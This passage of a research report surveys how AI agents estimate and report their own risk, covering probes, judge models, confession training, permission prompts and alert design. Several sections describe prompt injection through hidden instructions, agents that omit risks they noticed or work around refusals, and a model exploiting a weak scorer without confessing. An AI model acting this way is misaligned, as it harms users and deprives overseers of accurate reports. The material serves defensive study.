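On TruthfulQA, where agreement did badly, *The Confidence Manifold* reports AUCs of 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. A probe can also work before the model has written anything. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a probe on a small model that predicts future events reached an AUC of about 0.76 before the model began to reason. Simple probes may be enough, since *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes like the one above were better calibrated than larger ones across five open models, with 600 training examples per subject.

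It is less clear that probes are worth the trouble. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compared ways to predict when a model's answers to physics problems depend on shortcuts. A probe reached an AUC of 0.76, while a measure of how spread out the model's word probabilities were reached 0.73 and took much less compute. With 135 groups of problems, the difference was well within the margin of error.

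Probes also need access to activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Published results therefore come mostly from open models and provide little evidence about the strongest commercial agents. Like the failure detectors for robots, a probe is trained on past outcomes, so it may not work on a new kind of task.

### Asking a second model

The fourth method gives the agent's work to another model, or to a fresh copy of the same one. Kaddour and colleagues had a fresh copy review each finished piece of code. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own code an average 73% chance of being correct, but 35% of it was correct. Claude Opus 4.5 gave its code an average 61% chance, and 27% was correct.

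Asking the reviewer to look for bugs instead of checking that the code was correct produced better-calibrated estimates. In one case where the code failed, the ordinary reviewer approved a plausible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave out the new data, and gave it 25%. Over all 100 tasks, bug-hunting cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly twice the cost. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the improvement came from lowering every estimate by about the same amount, which simple rescaling did better. Claude's reviewer seemed to get better at telling good code from bad, but 100 tasks were too few to be sure.

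Judging whether an action is dangerous is different from predicting whether code will work. *AgentTrust* (2026) has a judge rate a proposed action on data exposure, effect on the system, risk to passwords and other credentials, whether it goes beyond the task, and how hard it would be to undo. The judge then recommends allowing the action, warning the user, blocking the action or sending it for review. The coding tool Claude Code also has an automatic check on actions.

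Judges can be accurate when they see what happened. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) used a panel of three models to decide whether harmful instruction files had exploited an agent. In a sample of runs where the models disagreed, the majority verdict agreed 93.6% of the time with people who had not seen the panel's answers. But the panel judged finished runs, and a judge that has to stop an action must decide before seeing its consequences.

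### Agents that label their own actions

Some agents rate the danger of each action themselves. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) presents a toolkit for building coding agents that includes security analysis. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, explains that the toolkit's instructions tell the agent to label each action it proposes as low, medium or high risk. The software can then ask the user to confirm every action, none of them, or only the risky ones.

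There appears to be no published measurement of how accurate these labels are. The most useful figure would be the share of dangerous actions that the agent labels low, because under the last of those settings the agent takes those actions without asking anyone. The results on stated confidence are grounds for caution, but they can't be used to estimate this figure, because an agent that badly overestimates its chance of fixing a bug may still recognize that a command to erase a disk is dangerous.

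### Mistaken or dishonest?

A model's report of its own risk can be wrong because the model has no better estimate, or because it represents a better estimate internally but gives the operator a different one. More training data or a better probe might fix the first problem.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to look for the second problem. Researchers ask a model the same question 50 times to find how often it is right, then train a probe to predict that rate from the model's activations. Separately, they find a direction in the activations that raises or lowers the confidence the model states. According to the summary in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the model encodes accuracy and stated confidence in perpendicular directions, so the internal signal of accuracy can change without changing the confidence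 the model states. Ordinary training may never have linked the two, so this is not evidence that the model is lying.

Agents may also leave out risks they have noticed. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) distinguishes agents that miss a risk from those that report it and go ahead anyway, and from those that warn the user only after producing something unsafe. Other agents avoid the danger and finish the job without mentioning it, so no harm follows, but the user never learns that the file they installed was dangerous.

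OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train directly for honest reporting. A version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request and was then prompted to write a "confession", which listed the instructions the answer should have followed, assessed whether it had followed each one, and noted anything uncertain. During training, a separate model scored the confession only for honesty and completeness. That score had no effect on the reward for the answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting that it had broken a rule.

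In one example, the model was asked to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences without getting the counts right, then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement. On average across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and did not confess 4.4% of the time.

The significance of that figure depends on how often the model breaks instructions. If it broke them in half of its answers, 4.4% would mean it failed to confess about 9% of its violations. If it broke them in a tenth of its answers, it would have failed to confess 44%.

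In a second, more encouraging experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the weak scorer in its answers, which became worse, while its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI argues that telling the truth is generally easier than inventing a consistent story that will get past the scorer. It is unclear whether that would hold for a model much more capable than its scorer, and OpenAI calls the work a small-scale proof of concept.

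Most of the missed confessions came from confusion, for example when the model did not realize it had made a mistake. Training for honesty can't add knowledge the model lacks. The confession also comes after the answer, so it can help an operator repair damage but can't prevent it. Investigators could compare a confession with the reasoning the model wrote as it worked, but the UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), finds that visible reasoning is becoming weaker evidence.

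### Self-report or separate judge?

When an agent reports the risk of an action, it can draw on everything it has read and done. If it created a temporary folder ten minutes ago, it has good grounds for calling the deletion of that folder low-risk. A judge that sees only the delete command can't tell the folder from one full of customer records. But the same context can corrupt the agent's report. Suppose a file contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to upload the company's passwords. The agent that follows those instructions also writes the risk label. A judge that sees only the upload command can't be misled by instructions it never reads. Showing the judge more of the agent's history would help it recognize the temporary folder, but would also expose it to the hidden instructions.

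Even a judge from another company is not fully independent. In Sánchez's tests, agents from six companies tended to get the same questions wrong, although how strongly depended on the grading. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict success before work began, the models agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. A judge may also favour familiar work. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code 23 percentage points higher than code from another model, but Gemini 3 Pro preferred GPT's code to its own.

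One way to combine the two is to use the more pessimistic one. For GPT-5.2-Codex, using the lower of the estimates made before and after the work gave a calibration error of 0.32, compared with 0.42 for the later estimate alone. OpenHands can apply the same rule to danger by keeping the highest rating from the agent's own label and other checks, with a crashed check counted as "high". This causes more interruptions, and it doesn't help when the agent and the judge miss the same danger. OpenHands therefore also has fixed rules, which don't depend on any model's output, for a few kinds of command, including large deletions and direct writes to a disk.

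## What should a risk report say?

A figure such as "30% chance of failure" gives an operator a reason to pay attention but not enough information to decide what to do. Suppose a drone is inspecting a bridge when fog begins to hide the cables from its cameras. The operator can let it continue, make it hover, call it back or take over the controls. The right choice depends on several things that the percentage leaves out.

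| Content | What the drone might report | What it helps the operator decide |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% chance of hitting a cable on this pass | Whether to intervene at all |
| Severity | A crash would destroy the drone, and two people are working below | How much risk to accept |
| Reversibility | It can turn back until it goes under the deck | Whether to decide now or wait |
| Cause | Fog; position and battery are normal | Which remedy to try |
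| Limits of competence | No tests in visibility under 50 metres | How far to believe the 30% |
| Time left to act | 40 seconds to the first cable | Whether there is time to investigate |
| Recommended action | Hover until the fog clears | What to do without weighing the rest |

Some of these items change how the operator should read the others. If visibility is worse than in any of the drone's tests, the 30% is little better than a guess. If the cause were a dirty lens instead of fog, hovering wouldn't help, and the operator would have to land the drone and wipe the lens.

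Reversibility determines how much the operator loses by waiting. While the drone can still turn back, the operator can wait a minute for the fog to clear and lose only a minute of battery. Under the deck, where the drone may lose its radio link, a decision to continue is final. The probability and severity of a crash could be the same in both places, but waiting to see makes sense only where the drone can still turn back.

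The time left also limits how long the report can be. If the operator needs $t_r$ seconds to read it, $t_d$ to decide and $t_a$ to act, it can help only if

$$t_r + t_d + t_a < T,$$

where $T$ is the time until the danger arrives. With 40 seconds left and 10 needed to stop the drone, the operator has 30 for reading and deciding. With 15 seconds left, there is time for little more than "Fog: hover now".

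### What the machine is doing, why, and what it expects

The best-known scheme for choosing such content comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning. They adapted their model from the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person notices the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and predicts what will happen next. The transparency model has three corresponding levels:

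- Level 1 covers what the agent is doing: its current state, goals and proposed actions. The drone is inspecting the third pier and plans to fly under the deck.
- Level 2 covers why: its reasoning and the constraints it has taken into account. The route around the bridge would use more battery than the drone has left.
- Level 3 covers what it expects, including its uncertainty. The drone expects to finish in four minutes, but cannot predict how fast the fog will thicken.

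In the drone's report, the recommended action belongs to level 1, the cause to level 2, and probability, severity and limits of competence to level 3. The model does not list reversibility or time left to act, although both would fit among the predictions.

An operator does not always need every level. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough, without the reasoning. They don't expect transparency to always raise trust, since an operator who learns that a machine is unreliable should trust it less. They expect more information to mean more work for the operator, because there is more to read. The machine can offset some of this by doing calculations the operator would otherwise do.

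### What operators did with more information

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the effect of adding information in steps. Participants directed a team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a Plan A and a second-choice Plan B. Everyone completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, Plan A was the wrong choice because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intentions.

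The simplest display showed only the plans. Another added the agent's reasons, such as the speed and capabilities of each vehicle. The fullest display also showed what the agent was unsure of, for example how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review of five such studies, gives the acceptance and rejection rates. The last column below is the average of the two rates, weighted by the five right and three wrong recommendations.

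| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Showing uncertainty helped mainly when the agent was wrong. People still accepted good plans as often as before, so it did not simply make them suspicious. Response time and workload did not increase. However, the conditions were favourable because the supporting information on the screen was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. In a real risk report, both the information and the recommendation can be wrong.

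Other experiments found that extra detail could undo the benefit. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, studied people guiding a convoy with an agent that suggested route changes. According to Bhaskara's summary of the convoy work, participants accepted fewer bad suggestions when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, but this improvement disappeared when the agent also gave the age of the fog report. An age of "1 hour" leaves the operator to work out whether the fog is still there. Saying that the fog may have cleared might have been more useful.

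A NASA experiment used a task closer to the bridge example. Trujillo, in *Operator Trust Function for Predicted Drone Arrival*, showed people a drone flying towards a target point and asked how confident they were that it would arrive within set limits. The simplest display showed only the flight path, and the most detailed added the predicted error, its possible range and the likelihood of each value. The choice of display had no statistically significant effect on confidence, but how far the drone strayed from its path and the participant's earlier ratings did have significant effects. With only nine participants and 30-second flights, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of the display. It also measured confidence, not decisions.

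Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in a meta-analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This is weaker than evidence that transparency has no average benefit. The average may also combine the effects of quite different displays, since the more transparent displays in Bhaskara's review added predictions in some experiments and information about uncertainty in others.

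The results on workload are more consistent, and they go against the prediction by Chen and colleagues. Three of the studies Bhaskara reviewed measured workload with a standard questionnaire, and none found that it rose with transparency. But the studies added little information, often an icon or a line of text.

### Which likelihood figure?

The 30% in the drone's report refers to one pass under one bridge. A designer could instead report how well the drone's obstacle detector performs in general, but that figure may be very different from the chance that a particular alert is correct. Suppose the detector makes 1,000 checks, and a cable is dangerously close in 20 of them. It alerts in 90% of the checks with a cable dangerously close and gives no alert in 90% of the clear checks.

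| | Cable close | No cable close | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alert | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detector is right in 900 of 1,000 checks, an overall reliability of 90%. But only 18 of its 116 alerts (16%) are true. When it is silent, it is right 99.8% of the time. These last two figures, called predictive values, depend on the base rate. In a part of the bridge where a cable is close in 200 of every 1,000 checks, 69% of the same detector's alerts would be true.

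Du, Huang and Yang (2020), in *Not All Information Is Equal*, compared these figures in an experiment with 60 people. The participants did a tracking task while looking for threats with the help of an imperfect detector. They saw either the detector's overall reliability, its predictive values, or its hit and correct-rejection rates, which are the two 90% figures that define the drone's detector. Those who saw hit and correct-rejection rates relied on the detector less appropriately and scored lower than the others, probably because these rates are of little use until the operator combines them with the base rate, which is hard to do in the middle of another task. Du and colleagues advise against showing these rates directly.

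Reporting overall reliability worked well in that experiment, but it can mislead operators when danger is rare. The drone's operator would see "90% reliable" beside an alert that has a 16% chance of being true.

### Commands and effects

The permission prompts of AI agents often leave out far more than the drone's report would. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, for example by deleting or leaking them. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these cases. In 80 of the 105, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, some of which were also among the 80, prompts showed a command without its effect on the user's files. Public complaints show how such cases happen but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

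In one of their examples, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace a word in a file just outside the project folder. The prompt displayed a dense one-line script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched for the result. It also offered to stop asking about the editing command in future, although that command can change any file the agent can reach. A prompt that stated the effect, reach and reversibility could read:

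> This command will replace "hello" with "replaced" on one line of /home/user/foo, which is outside your project folder. It won't change any other file or send anything off this computer. It doesn't keep a copy of the old version. Do you want to allow this edit once, save a copy and then allow it, refuse it, or put this file off limits?

The last two options differ because an agent may respond to a refusal by looking for another way to do the same thing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners. One had refused several requests, then watched the agent carry on without asking, and could not tell whether the agent was still respecting the refusals.

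Salerno and colleagues also surveyed 115 practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 81% were more willing to grant access with clear limits, and 69% were less willing when deletion was involved. Interviewees also considered whether they could undo an action, and one relied on backups and the version-control system Git to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues therefore propose, but did not test, prompts that show users whether and how they can reverse an action, with stronger warnings for actions that are hard to undo.

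The damage reports suggest that telling operators how hard the harm would be to repair would often be informative. Of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user had recovered, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved permanent loss. A prompt that labels every deletion "high risk" would hide these differences.

The better prompt can be hard to write because the effect may not be visible in the command. The effect of running a setup script, for instance, depends on the code inside it. The agent may not know the effect either. In 68% of the reports that revealed how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

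### When each step looks harmless

Even an accurate description of one action can leave out the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. Some steps later, the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The problem is visible only to someone who connects where the file came from with the instruction to send only totals.

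Hossain and colleagues tested four prompts on 80 volunteers, 20 for each design. Each volunteer judged twelve requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The first prompt briefly described the action, and the second gave its exact details. The third added the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but summarized the consequence in one statement, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. It linked that statement to the relevant events and left the verdict to the user.

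| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 27 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 32 |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 44 |
| Same facts, organized by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 43 |

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from adding information. Organizing that information by consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the full log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each design.

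The consequence statements in this experiment were also always correct, but in a separate test, the software that would have to produce them detected 107 of 120 violations. A user who has come to rely on the summary could easily approve one of the 13 it missed. Hossain and colleagues call for an experiment with deliberately wrong summaries to test whether this happens.

### The cost of reading

In this experiment, unlike the vehicle experiments, more content had clear drawbacks. Compared with the brief description, the prompt organized by consequence doubled the decision time, raised the workload score by more than half, and made people refuse more harmless requests.

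These drawbacks matter more when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe and people behave as they did in the experiment. Replacing the brief prompt with the consequence prompt would stop about 3 more unsafe actions. It would also block about 58 more harmless ones and, if the median times are typical, add nearly five hours of reading. The change would be well worth making if the three actions would have leaked customer records, but not if they would only have changed temporary files.

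Users also sometimes skip long reports. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of limited time, fatigue or too much information. Yet 58% wanted permanent logs of what agents had done. A system can keep these logs for later investigation without including them in every prompt.

A designer can therefore save the full report for actions that are hard to undo or that go beyond the task, and put the supporting detail behind a link. Current products seldom work this way. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review by an AI model, with little transparency or control.

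Another way to shorten the report is to make more actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes provisionally until the user accepts them. The user sees which files changed instead of predicting the changes from a command. Reading a secret file still needs permission in advance, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as before, about 99% of the time, and interrupted the user less.

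## In what form should the risk be shown?

A delivery robot with a 30% chance of missing its deadline could report this as a percentage, a phrase such as "may be late", an amber light, a frequency ("3 in 10 trips like this are late"), a picture of the possible arrival times, a tone or a vibration. Some of these forms are more precise and others are quicker to take in, but only sound and touch reach an operator who is looking elsewhere.

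### Words

AI agents already write to their users in sentences, so the easiest way for them to express risk is with a word like "likely". But readers attach very different probabilities to the same word. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human readings of 115 such expressions. The average was 0% for "impossible" and 99% for "definite", but an average doesn't show how much readers disagree. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, people take "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

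How people interpret a probability word also depends on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites experiments in which people read the same word as a higher probability when the event was common or its consequences were severe. A drone operator may therefore think "likely to hit a person" means a higher chance than "likely to hit a branch", even if the drone's estimate is 70% for both. If the operator then gives the risk to a person extra weight because it is more severe, they count the severity twice.

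Saying that a task is "unlikely to succeed" rather than "likely to fail" can imply a different chance of failure. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compares the numbers that 19 language models assigned to 11 expressions of probability with averages from 20 studies of people. In the human averages, "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, not 100%, so "unlikely to succeed" implies a chance of failure 15 percentage points higher than "likely to fail" does.

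The models ranked the words in the same order as people but interpreted most of them as somewhat higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. If an agent uses the word as it interprets it, its user will tend to underestimate the risk.

A designer could correct for this by measuring how often a model's answers are correct when it uses a given expression, such as "likely". Duan and colleagues fitted a number to each expression in this way. Software could then print that number beside the word, as in "likely (70%)".

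### Numbers, frequencies and colours

A percentage is more precise than a word, but it doesn't specify what it is a percentage of. A frequency does, as in "3 of the last 10 trips down this corridor were late." *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues) cites an experiment in which more medical experts correctly judged how likely a positive test was to be right when they saw counts. The bridge drone's operator would probably also judge an alert more accurately from "18 of the last 116 alerts were true" than from a 90% hit rate and a 2% base rate, which require a good deal of calculation.

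Operators may also mistake a frequency for a count of real trips. A robot in a new building has made no similar trips, so its "3 in 10" may come from a simulation. The report should then give the risk as "3 in 10 simulated trips."

Colour bands are quick to read but discard the most information. If green means at least an 80% chance of success and amber means 50–79%, then 51% and 79% look the same while 79% and 80% look different. This does little harm if the operator would do the same thing anywhere within a band, but more if one operator needs 60% before letting the robot proceed and another needs 75%.

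The choice among numerical forms may matter less. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people used an imperfect aid to help them judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. The aid showed its certainty as a rating, a likelihood ratio such as 39:1, or a percentage. None of these forms improved people's use of the aid.

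### Pictures of a distribution

A single percentage describes the risk for only one limit. If one person needs the robot's delivery within 8 minutes and another can wait 12, they need different percentages from the same forecast. A graph of the whole distribution of possible delivery times can serve both.

The familiar picture is a density curve, which is high over likely values and low over unlikely ones. To read a probability from it, people have to compare areas by eye. Kay and colleagues designed the quantile dot plot so that people could count instead. The computer divides the distribution into $n$ equally probable slices and puts one dot in each:

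$$x_i = F^{-1}\!\left(\frac{i - 0.5}{n}\right), \qquad i = 1, \ldots, n.$$

Here $F(x)$ is the probability that the result is at most $x$, and $F^{-1}$ turns a probability back into a value. Dots with similar values form a stack, so the plot keeps the rough shape of the curve. With 20 dots, each dot represents a 5% chance. If three dots lie beyond the robot's deadline, the robot has about a 15% chance of being late.

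Kay and colleagues tested the plots on 541 people, most of whom already used a bus-arrival app. Participants looked at a forecast and estimated, for example, the chance that a bus would come within ten minutes. When the true probability was 50%, the spread of their estimates (the standard deviation) was about 11 percentage points with 20 dots and 13 with a density curve. The spread was also 13 with 100 dots, probably because few people will count that many. The spread was largest, at 16, with a plot made of thin stripes.

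Reading a display more accurately does not guarantee better decisions, so Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) paid people according to their decisions in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. Each of the 408 participants used one of ten displays to make 40 choices about when to go to a bus stop. They earned coins for time spent at home or at their destination and lost coins for time spent waiting. After each choice, they saw when the bus came.

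By the end, people who saw a 50-dot plot were making choices worth about 97% of the best possible average payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only the most likely arrival time. A cumulative curve, which shows the chance of still catching the bus at each moment, did nearly as well.

The results for text were uneven. Some participants read a sentence giving a time and the chance that the bus would arrive then or later. Sentences with a 60% or 99% chance worked nearly as well as a 20-dot plot, but people who got an 85% chance did little better than those with no information about uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues note that a sentence gives only one point on the distribution, so people can't adapt it to what a particular trip is worth. They see no reason to expect 60% or 99% to beat 85% in other settings.

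Bus riders in this experiment had two advantages over most operators. They saw the result of every choice, which let them learn to use the display, and the forecasts were right because the experimenters drew the arrival times from known distributions. An operator may wait months to see a failure, and a robot with a wrong model will put its dots in the wrong places. Dot plots suit quantities such as time, distance or remaining battery. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, a row of ten symbols with three filled in shows a 30% chance in the same way.

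### Alarms with several levels

An operator with several other tasks may not have time to study a plot. A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, replaces "on" and "off" with several levels that show how likely the alert is to be true.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, had four people do a tracking task while watching a four-number display for a signal. They concluded that graded alarms could help people divide their attention between tasks and did not necessarily add to their workload. With so few participants, the experiment is better evidence that graded alarms can help than that they usually do.

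Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, ran a larger test with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students ordered supplies and also decided whether to repair containers that an automatic checker had flagged. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty. Each version of the checker flagged 68 containers but sorted them into one, two or three colours. Before the main test, the students practised with their version and learned how often each colour was right.

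| Version | Colour | Alerts | Share that were true | Alerts answered with a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One colour | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two colours | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three colours | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students with the graded alarms made fewer needless repairs, but the number of faults they missed did not change significantly. The table suggests why the effects differ. If students had chosen at random among alerts of the same colour, they would have made about 22 needless repairs with one colour, 11 with two and 9 with three. They would have repaired about 16, 17 and 20 of the 30 faulty containers, respectively. With about 15 students per version, the experiment could easily have missed such a small increase in faulty containers repaired.

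The students may not have used all the levels. They ignored nearly every yellow alert in the three-colour version, and Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that they may have treated yellow as "all clear" and used the system as an ordinary alarm. In that case, much of the benefit would have come from a stricter threshold rather than the extra colours. The same laboratory later tested an ordinary alarm with that stricter threshold, and people missed fewer faults than with either graded alarm.

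The case for graded alerts is stronger when operators can check an alert before acting. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey gave some participants a button that revealed whether a container was faulty. People with the one-colour alarm checked 92% of its alerts. People with the two-colour alarm checked 92% of the yellow alerts but 37% of the red ones, and repaired the rest of the red ones without checking. They made about 54 checks instead of 63, completed more supply orders, and made no more mistakes than the one-colour group.

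If every alert needs a check before anyone can act, the operator can use the colours to decide where to start. The operator would find about nine faults by checking ten red alerts, and about three by checking ten yellow alerts.

These figures depend on faults being common. If only 3% of containers were faulty and the checker were otherwise the same, about a third of the red alerts would be true, instead of 88%. People would probably learn to doubt the red alerts as well.

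Results from aviation are less favourable. In four experiments with a cockpit traffic display, Colcombe found that alarms with higher false-alarm rates made people worse at tracking and at a memory task. Adding a middle level of alert did not offset this effect. Wiczorek and Manzey doubt that the published version of this work tested a likelihood alarm, because its levels indicated the distance between aircraft.

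### Sound, touch and the edge of attention

Sound can reach an operator who isn't watching the screen, but speech can be slow. Stanton and Baber's *Comparing Verbal Media for Alarm Handling* found that people took longer to respond to spoken alarms than to written ones, although they handled the faults about equally well. A listener has to wait for the end of a sentence and can't glance back at it.

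Visual displays compete even more for people's attention in automated driving, because the person in the car may be reading or typing. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze and colleagues (2019) displayed a simulated car's uncertainty to participants as a stylized heartbeat with a number while they worked on a visual search task. Participants took over more safely with the display, but it also increased their workload and interfered with the search task.

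Vibration can show risk while leaving the operator's eyes free. *Feeling Uncertain* (Driessen, 2019) describes a belt with 16 small motors that researchers from Delft University of Technology and the Honda Research Institute tested on 14 people in a driving simulator. The participants drove manually at about 120 km/h through fog that hid everything more than 33 metres away. If the car had detected another vehicle and its lane, the motor pointing towards that vehicle vibrated, more strongly as a collision came closer. If the car had detected the vehicle but not its lane, the vibration swept back and forth between the directions of the two lanes once a second.

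The researchers recorded the smallest time to collision during each encounter with a slow vehicle ahead. Time to collision is the number of seconds until impact if neither vehicle changes speed or direction, so a larger minimum means a safer encounter.

| What the belt did | Average smallest time to collision |
|---|---|
| Stayed silent until the car knew the lane | 1.2 s |
| Gave an early sweeping signal | 2.6 s |
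| Gave an early precise signal | 3.9 s |

The sweeping signal, which showed uncertainty, was clearly better than silence. But it also came earlier, so showing uncertainty may not be what helped. The sweep began 9 seconds before a collision, or about 100 metres away for a car at 120 km/h approaching one at 80. The belt without the sweep gave its first signal at 33 metres, about 3 seconds before a collision. To isolate the effect of the sweep, the researchers would need to compare it with an equally early vibration that only meant "vehicle ahead".

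One driver found the sweep very intuitive, but another could not tell whether the belt's signal was meant to convey uncertainty or was just hard to interpret.

### Urgency is not certainty

The chemical-plant experiments used red, amber and yellow to show how likely an alert was to be true, whereas cockpits and hospitals use similar colours to show how urgent an alert is.

The US rule for alerts in large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1322, defines three categories. A warning requires the crew's immediate awareness and immediate response. A caution also requires immediate awareness, but the response can come later. An advisory requires awareness and may require a later response. Warnings are red, cautions are amber or yellow, and advisories can be any colour except red or green. Warnings and cautions must also get the crew's attention through at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound.

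IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical equipment, sets priority by how bad the harm could be if nobody responds and how soon it could begin:

| Possible harm | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low or no alarm |

Neither set of categories depends on how likely the alert is to be true. Urgency and likelihood should be kept separate because a possible engine fire needs immediate attention even if the detector is right only half the time, while a reading light that has certainly failed can wait. If amber meant "50% likely" on one panel and "respond later" on another, a pilot might delay responding to a fire because the alert was uncertain.

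A display can avoid this by using colour and sound for urgency and a number for likelihood. The fire alert could be red, with "50% likely: check engine temperature now" beside it. A number is safer than a word because people tend to take the same word to mean a higher probability when the danger is severe. The plant experiments don't show how well people would use such a display, since every fault there was equally urgent.

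### What people prefer

In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, Ingram, Moreton and colleagues had 74 people accept or reject an image classifier's labels for 160 images, half of them cropped and blurred. The classifier showed its confidence as a percentage, a bar graph of the most likely labels, or a colour for high, medium or low. A fourth version did not show its confidence.

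People typically preferred the versions with confidence information, but this information did not appear to improve their trust, which depended mainly on whether the classifier was right. Increasing trust overall would have been a poor goal anyway, since some labels were wrong.

Users' ratings can identify a bad display. In a study by Kay and colleagues, participants rated the striped plot 35 out of 100 for ease of use and the other plots about 60, and they also read the striped plot least precisely. The ratings were less help in choosing among the other plots. Participants gave the density curve 66 for visual appeal and the 20-dot plot only 43, although they read the dots more precisely.

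Drivers' ratings of the vibrating belt's signals also didn't match how well the signals worked. On a scale from −2 to 2, drivers in fog rated the precise signal 1.41 for usefulness and the sweeping signal 1.37, even though the precise one gave them 1.3 seconds more before a collision. A driver who has just avoided a car in fog can't easily tell how much closer it would have come with a different signal.

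Ratings can help identify displays that people see little point in. When rain interfered with the car's sensors but left the road visible, drivers rated the sweeping signal only 0.16, and drivers who see little point in it may switch it off. People can also dislike a display for reasons unrelated to how well it works. Five participants in Kay and colleagues' study worried that if the app showed them the uncertainty, missing the bus would be their own fault.

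## How likely must trouble be before the machine raises an alert?

If a machine estimates its risk continuously, someone has to decide how high the estimate must be to trigger an alert. A low threshold catches more dangers but interrupts people with more false alarms.

### Four outcomes and one threshold

Signal detection theory, which began as a theory of electronic signals and spread to psychology and medicine, sorts these decisions into four outcomes:

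| | Danger | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Hit | False alarm |
| No alert | Miss | Correct silence |

The hit rate is the share of dangers that set off an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that do.

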